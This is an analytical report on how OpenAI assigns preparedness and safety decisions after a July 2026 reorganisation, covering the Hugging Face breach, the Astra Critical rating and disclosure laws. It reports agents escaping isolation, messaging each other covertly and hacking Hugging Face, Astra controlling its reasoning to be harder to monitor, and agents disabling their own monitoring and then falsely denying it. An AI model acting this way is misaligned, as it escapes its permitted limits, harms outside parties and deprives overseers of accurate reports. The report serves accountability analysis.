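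Still, Columbia is a single case, and investigators studied it knowing how it ended. It cannot show how often programmes with the same structure fly safely, or how many accidents an independent authority would prevent. NASA also had written engineering requirements, so everyone could see when a manager was waiving one. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" risk, a standard so loose that its leaders could accept more danger without formally waiving anything, so an independent authority would first need clearer rules to enforce.

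The bank study and the Columbia report both support giving the people who assess risk high rank, their own resources and some independence from those responsible for delivery. Neither tested whether one team should cover every subject. The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about merging safety into research than about dividing preparedness work by area. The July change could even be an improvement if the area leads were independent of research and somebody had the time to compare their findings.

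### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind assign the work

The written policies of OpenAI's main rivals differ most in whether they name a responsible person. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved relevant training and release decisions and had to make sure the policy had enough resources. Staff could report breaches to this officer anonymously, or go to the board if the report concerned the officer's own conduct. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, received the safety reports too. Google DeepMind referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", without explaining who sat on them or what they could decide. Anthropic scored 49% for risk governance, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 12%. Anthropic has since issued version 3 of its policy, which dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, so its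 score may no longer hold. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's officer was independent, because Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the role was meant to make the decisions or to challenge them.

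## What has happened to preparedness decisions since the change

When OpenAI reassigned its preparedness work at the end of July, it was already dealing with a serious incident. Earlier that month, models it was testing had left the environment meant to isolate them and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July. On 7 August, it announced that its next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

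### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so the breach happened during preparedness work. OpenAI has not said which team ran the tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running on this model were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and some broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' usual limits to see what they could do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, that the models had followed the goal they were given,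 but in an unexpected way.

The first signs came about two months before the July change. According to OpenAI, an agent left a message for other agents on 12 May, and another reached the internet two weeks later. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. In early July the agents caused an outage. The security team opened an incident, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and let the tests resume. The leaders handling the incident did not know that agents had been passing messages on a shared board, or what this meant. Within a week the agents had found new ways out and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

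OpenAI already used software to read models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. It estimated that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

These failures all predate the July change. In late May OpenAI still had a Preparedness team and a full-time head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it. That weakens the argument that restoring the old team would solve the problem. It is harder to judge how well the team did its job, because OpenAI has not identified the internal team that saw the signs or said whether anyone told Scandinaro.

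OpenAI promised a review of the breach. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that outside advisers were helping with the review and that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing it. The day before, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided reporters' questions about the breach.

In the August account, OpenAI admitted weaknesses in how it had escalated the early warnings. It promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Rules on stopping and restarting runs would fill a gap in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI described them only in outline, as it did the other rules, and did not name the people who would hold those powers. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report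 the same day. It focused on the models' behaviour and alignment, so the public account of which staff knew what, and when, comes mainly from OpenAI.

### Whether the July model was already Critical

Several outside experts thought the breach showed that OpenAI already had a Critical model. A second Fortune article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode as saying that the research model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

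OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the rating. It has never announced a Critical rating for the research model, and on 1 September it called Astra the first model it had rated Critical.

There are reasonable arguments for a lower rating. Johnson pointed out that one of the two Critical conditions requires attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this case may not have been severe enough. OpenAI also wrote that by pooling their work, the agents got well beyond what any one of them might have achieved, whereas the framework's threshold describes what "the model" can do. It is unclear whether many copies count as one model. But a rating that considers only one copy at a time is not much use if many copies can together break into another company.

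The rating mattered because the framework's rule on halting development applies to Critical models. OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs, which is close to what the rule would have required, but it did not publicly settle whether the rule applied.

OpenAI had been in a similar dispute in February. According to Nolan, safety experts accused it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level in cybersecurity, without the protections against misaligned behaviour that the framework requires during heavy internal use. OpenAI replied that those protections were needed only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Johnson argued in July that the models that attacked Hugging Face clearly had it. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not extended its strongest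 safeguards to all internal tests, although a test may not count as "deployment" under the framework.

Both disputes were about how to read the framework. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is supposed to settle such questions. In its July statement to Fortune, OpenAI mentioned the SSC but did not say whether the SAG had considered the research model's rating.

### How OpenAI rated and slowed Astra

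Astra had no part in the breach. OpenAI's tests of the model in early August showed a large improvement in cyber ability, and on the night of 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It told Axios first, the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The results were only days old, so the testers' finding had quickly reached people who could restrict work on the model.

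OpenAI described three measures with different causes, though press coverage tends to treat them as a single pause. The first was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models that OpenAI planned to release. It was a response to the Hugging Face breach and covered some of Astra's training. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August without giving its dates, so the decision to begin it may have come before the July change. If so, the new area leads were not responsible for it.

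The second measure followed from the tests of Astra. From 7 August, OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, while other work on the model continued. A significant amount of the paused work was still on hold on 18 August, when OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems first.

The third was a hold on OpenAI's largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

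On 1 September OpenAI announced in a post that Astra was Critical and said the model's safeguards were already good enough for release. It released Astra two days later.

OpenAI slowed Astra while the rating was uncertain, and it considered the safeguards ready by the time it announced the rating. The public therefore never saw OpenAI apply the framework's rule on halting development to a model it acknowledged was Critical.

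A sensible explanation is that OpenAI started on the safeguards early, as the framework calls for. But a company could also keep a rating provisional until it was ready to release the model, so that its strictest rule never applied. Outsiders can't tell which happened because OpenAI has not published the date of the SAG's judgement.

### The safeguards at release

OpenAI released Astra with the refusals, monitoring and restricted access for customers that its system card describes. It also added protections for its own use of the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encryption of saved copies and an alignment evaluation that can block a version before staff use it. According to the system card, OpenAI also restricted the use of new versions for a period before making them more widely available to staff as coding agents. These internal protections matter because in July the danger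 came from models inside the company.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a staged rollout of the model, first to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and then to paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

OpenAI tested whether Astra would repeat July's behaviour by giving it very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Astra never attacked them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, according to OpenAI's post of 1 September. The launch announcement gives 48% for what appears to be the same test.

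Other evidence was less reassuring, and OpenAI published some of it. The system card reports tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured how well Astra could control its written reasoning. Astra followed instructions about what its reasoning should look like in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that ability could more easily hide its intentions from a monitor. AISI did not test whether Astra evaded monitors. It had limited time and did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

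OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model" at launch. Six days later, on 9 September, it added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable. Later that month AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's and AISI's results come from different tests, so both can be accurate, but AISI's result weakens OpenAI's general claim.

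Whoever approved the release had to weigh a strong result on the test modelled on the events of July against clear evidence that Astra would be harder to monitor. The framework's standard for safeguards is loose enough that reasonable people could have either approved or rejected the release.

### Who approved the decisions

OpenAI has not said who made that decision or any of its other decisions about Astra. It published its main statements in August and September under the company's name and used "we" throughout.

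The table lists the main steps and whom OpenAI publicly identified with each.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Whom OpenAI identified |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | "An internal team" |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident, and later resumed the tests | The security team, and unnamed leaders |
| 24 July | OpenAI promised a full review of the breach | The SSC, as overseer |
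| 6–7 August | OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and paused some work | "We" |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted its large training run | "We" |
| 1 September | OpenAI rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient | "We" |
| 3 September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra | "We" |
| 17 November | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | "We" |

The system cards follow the same pattern. OpenAI introduced its ratings for GPT-6 Astra with the words "we determined", and used the same words for GPT-6.2 in the passage that Mowshowitz quoted. Neither passage mentions Saachi Jain, the area leads or the SAG.

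Nothing suggests that OpenAI departed from the framework's procedure for these decisions, but the company has published nothing that would let an outsider check. In a September post about automating its research, quoted by Kahn, OpenAI wrote that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", but it did not say which people.

The GPT-6.2 release offers some evidence that findings were reaching people who could act on them. OpenAI's testers found that the new models were easier to trick than earlier ones, and OpenAI adjusted when the models would refuse high-risk requests. It also fixed the weak refusals of biological requests that SecureBio had reported. That weakness was new, since the equivalent test version of GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests. But both problems were fairly easy to fix, and neither is known to have put the launch date at risk.

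### Outside evidence for the Critical rating

On 1 December AISI published results that support OpenAI's rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It was the hardest in a series of such networks that AISI had built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Both Astra models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

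Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The test also covered only one network, while one of the framework's Critical conditions concerns "many" well-defended systems. The result is more relevant to the other condition, which concerns planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from a general goal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, provides similar evidence. The average success rate across Irregular's simulated attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra, although Astra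 solved none of the hardest challenges in a separate set.

AISI's result gives good reason to think OpenAI was right not to rate Astra lower, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failure mildly supports OpenAI's decision to leave Sol at High. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result is not evidence about the safeguards. AISI did not include July's research model, so the result also does not show whether OpenAI should have rated that model Critical.

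### What the Astra case can show about the arrangement

Astra shows that, soon after the July change, OpenAI was able to give a model its most serious rating and delay some work on it at considerable cost. This is evidence against any prediction that the change would stop serious findings from reaching OpenAI's leaders.

A warning got lost in May, when OpenAI had a head of preparedness, but the company acted on one within days in August, when it had separate area leads. The breach happened between the two and is probably a better explanation for the difference than the change in structure. By August, every senior person at OpenAI had reason to take a cybersecurity finding seriously, and reporters and outside experts were already asking about the Critical threshold.

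The two warnings also differed in kind. Astra's consisted of test results in a category with its own threshold and, according to OpenAI, its own research leader. The May warning was odd behaviour in the company's research systems that did not obviously belong to cybersecurity, biology or self-improvement. An organisation divided by risk area should be good at passing on warnings like Astra's, but it could easily be worse at passing on ones like May's unless somebody is responsible for looking for problems that fit no category.

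No other company provides a useful comparison. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra delay might be the first public example of a leading AI developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Without similar cases, nobody can say whether a company with a central preparedness team would have acted sooner or paused more of its work.

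A harder case, in which senior researchers disputed an area lead's finding, may already have happened without becoming public. If the area lead prevailed, the only public sign might be a delayed model release.

### Departures and dismissals

Some employees gave Wired a less favourable picture of how OpenAI makes these decisions, describing pressure to ship. Mark Chen had argued in Wired in July for involving safety staff earlier. Pressure to ship would affect preparedness work if it shortened tests or made people reluctant to report bad results. AISI did not finish its tests of Astra, which suggests that at least one outside tester was short of time but does not show that anyone inside OpenAI softened a finding.

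David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI responded that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. The Astra delay supports the claim about slowing down.

Robinson's departure matters here because outsiders learn about preparedness findings mainly from the system cards. OpenAI kept publishing them, and the GPT-6.2 card, released in November, still included unflattering results. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some tests. That is a good sign for public reporting, but Robinson's complaint was about the culture in which OpenAI makes its decisions, and OpenAI could make a poor decision and still report its findings candidly.

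At around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. On 8 October they published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership, arguing that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News reported.

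Both claims could be true. A company that holds dangerous technical information needs rules about who sees it, and people can break those rules with good intentions. Even a justified dismissal could discourage colleagues if they were unsure what the rules allowed. OpenAI did not describe the information or what the three had done with it in the statement CBS News quoted, so outsiders cannot judge whether the penalty was fair.

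No public information shows that the three were among the staff who report to the area leads, or connects their dismissal to a particular preparedness finding. The dismissals are more relevant for their possible effect on other staff, who are unlikely to use OpenAI's procedure for raising concerns if they expect to lose their jobs for it.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI became more open about misbehaving agents during the autumn. In early September, Kahn reported evidence that a separate group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, which the company had failed to disclose. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, which adds to the evidence that problems were building up before the July change, but OpenAI decided to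 publish them after it.

OpenAI described two further cases, both recent, on 20 October. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too determined to finish their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

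These two cases matter to whether findings reach decision-makers, because if an agent can weaken the automated monitoring, the teams that the monitoring is supposed to alert may never hear of a problem. OpenAI did discover and publish both cases, so some part of its oversight still worked. It has not said who is responsible for the fix, which could be the job of the cybersecurity lead, the self-improvement lead, the alignment researchers or the security team.

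## What OpenAI must disclose about who is responsible

California and the European Union require OpenAI to explain how it manages the most serious risks from its models, but not to tell the public which team does the work or who leads it. OpenAI could therefore make the July change without announcing it. European regulators are entitled to more information than the public. The promises OpenAI made at the White House in September could lead to some new information by the end of January 2027.

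### What California requires in a published framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires each of these companies to publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, reviews test results before releasing a model, and manages risks from its internal use of models. Another subject is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

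The law does not define those practices, so a company could describe them in a detailed organisation chart or in a single paragraph. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

OpenAI kept the section on responsibility in its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it published to meet SB 53, to less than a page. The section makes one legal entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with the California law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for complying with the EU code, but it does not mention any team.

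SB 53 also requires OpenAI to publish a report with each new frontier model. OpenAI must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not have to identify which of its own staff tested the model. A system card can serve as this report.

OpenAI must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. OpenAI does not have to identify who made the assessment.

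### Whether OpenAI had to publish the July change

Under SB 53, a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. For a change at the end of July, the deadline would have fallen around 30 August. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that SB 53 does not define the term.

The duty probably did not apply to the July change. It covers modifications to the framework, and OpenAI's framework never assigned any work to the Preparedness team. Its descriptions of tests, thresholds and safeguards could all remain true after the work moved to other people.

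A court would probably start with the published text, because the 30-day rule follows directly from the duty to publish a framework. But SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and OpenAI may have internal documents that gave the Preparedness team particular duties. Rewriting those documents could count as modifying an organisational protocol even if the public text stayed the same.

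The reference in that text to the head of preparedness's right to propose changes may be out of date. If OpenAI has abolished the post, the reference is wrong, but removing it would hardly change how the company manages risk.

Companies have a reason to be vague about who is responsible, because they can reorganise freely if their framework never named anyone. If a framework names a responsible officer, as Anthropic's policy did, the company has to consider whether abolishing that post is a material modification.

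There is no sign that OpenAI has revised its governance framework since July. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published policies, compared the framework's web page on 21 July and 11 August and found that the only difference was a new featured article. It recorded another change to the recommended reading on 19 August and only changes to the layout and related links on 9 September.

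Those comparisons cover the web page, not the PDF that contains the framework, so they could have missed an edit to the PDF. However, the PDF still lists the head of preparedness and has no changelog. OpenAI promises in the PDF to publish a changelog, with its reasons, within 30 days of any material update.

OpenAI has committed to assessing the framework at least once every 12 months from the date the California law took effect, so the first assessment is due around the start of January 2027. It has to publish any material update that results, but it doesn't have to publish the assessment itself.

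The promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework may not trigger the 30-day rule, because OpenAI designated its governance framework as its SB 53 framework. It is less clear whether the rule covers changes to who approves a release. The governance framework leaves those approval rules to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, so changing the appendix could arguably modify both documents.

### Misleading statements and whistleblowers

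SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. The ban also covers statements outside formal documents, so it could apply to the OpenAI spokesperson's statement to reporters in August that the company had not disbanded the Preparedness team.

A case over that statement would be hard to win. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and OpenAI may define the team more broadly than the Financial Times did. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The ban does not require OpenAI to answer questions, so the company can decline to name its area leads.

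The law is more useful against a company that has broken a specific written promise. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group alleged that the release had violated SB 53, while OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The group could compare the release with safeguards that OpenAI had promised in writing, but critics of the July change have no such promise to cite.

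SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job includes "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, which include harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases of models deceiving their developer. Protection depends on a person's duties, so someone who tests models for these risks stays protected if they change teams but keep doing that work. Someone who moves from testing to more general research might lose this protection, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect them if they reported that the company had broken SB 53.

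Protected staff can take a serious concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. OpenAI must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. From 2027 the attorney general will publish an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed.

### What the EU code requires

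The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with responsibility much more directly. Its signatories commit to defining who is responsible for managing "systemic" risks, according to a summary by ISMS.online, a compliance software company. This adds to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories face a lighter administrative burden when they show that they comply with the act.

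The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) divides that responsibility into four parts:

- overseeing how the company manages systemic risk
- managing the risks themselves, which the code calls ownership
- supporting and monitoring that work
- giving the board or another independent body assurance that it is adequate

The chapter also describes an allocation of responsibility that regulators will presume to be good enough. The executives who run research or product development can own the risks, but at least one other executive, with no responsibility for either, has to support and monitor the work.

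The area leads' known reporting line runs through Mark Chen's research organisation, so it does not include an executive independent of research. OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to someone outside that line, such as its chief compliance officer. It could also meet the commitment another way, since the code's allocation of responsibility is only one acceptable route. Still, the code treats independence from research as the normal arrangement, which supports the critics of the July merger.

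The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, is entitled to a full account of who is responsible. Signatories agree to give it their complete framework, and any update, within five business days of confirming it. The public may get only a summary. OpenAI calls its governance framework "our publicly available summary" of a separate Safety and Security Framework.

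The AI Office may therefore already know who is responsible for each risk area. If the July change altered the responsibilities set out in the full document, OpenAI should have sent the office an update. Neither the full document nor any update is public.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Paypers mentions no duty to name the staff or teams responsible, so the act may add little to what the public can already learn about OpenAI's organisation.

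Audits required by Illinois's SB 315 could eventually reveal more. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the measure as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the state's House passed the audit requirement unanimously in May 2026, the day before OpenAI published its governance framework.

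An auditor checking whether OpenAI follows its own procedures would have to find out who carries them out and whether those people have the time and authority to do so. An outsider could learn much more about the arrangement this way, but the public would benefit only if the published findings included these details.

### The White House Accord

OpenAI has also promised to have a particular kind of safety team. It and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

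The accord has four layers, described in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). First, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Second, an internal team makes sure that those controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the auditors.

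Most of the area leads' work belongs in the first layer, because they are responsible for testing models and, probably, for safeguards. The second layer, which resembles the internal audit role missing from the Preparedness Framework, needs people who can check that work. If OpenAI gave this job to the area leads, they would be checking their own work.

The companies later agreed to deadlines with a looser description of the team. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each must form "an internal team to monitor model safety" by 31 December. Staff who monitor models could fit that description without checking anyone else's controls. OpenAI might therefore be able to meet the deadline by naming existing staff, perhaps under the name Preparedness, and still fall short of what it signed in September.

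OpenAI has not publicly said which group will fill the role. Its Safety and Security Committee is the obvious candidate for the board's part, and the companies aim to have a board committee meet on compliance by 31 January 2027. They must hire an outside auditor by 31 December, but have not set a date for the auditor to finish.

Outsiders may learn little even if OpenAI meets every deadline. The companies specifically agreed to announce only one item, a roadmap for technical safety controls, also due by 31 December. OpenAI could form the team and hire the auditor without publicly naming either.

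### A possible stock market filing

A prospectus for OpenAI's planned stock market listing could describe its safety governance, but the company has not published one. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay the listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Axios). OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, which would let it put off a public filing for longer.

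A prospectus normally identifies a company's directors and top executives and explains the main risks to investors. OpenAI's would more likely discuss Chen or the board committee than the person in charge of biological testing. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu, but investors cannot learn from such a warning who manages those risks.

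For now, outsiders depend heavily on reporters for this kind of information. Basu noted that on the day OpenAI signed the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

| Rule | What it reveals about who does the work | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Internal governance practices, in as much detail as OpenAI chooses | The public | Now; material modifications within 30 days |
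| EU code | Who oversees, manages, monitors and checks systemic risks | The AI Office in full; the public may see only a summary | Within five business days of OpenAI confirming its framework or an update |
| RAISE Act | A safety framework; no known duty to name a team | The public | From 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Whatever auditors need to know to do their checks | Independent auditors; possibly the public | Every year from 2028 |
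| White House Accord | Reports from the internal team and the auditors | A board committee; the public only if OpenAI chooses | Team and auditor by 31 December 2026; board meeting planned by 31 January 2027 |
| Stock market prospectus | Directors, top executives and the main risks | Investors and the public | Only if OpenAI goes ahead with a listing |
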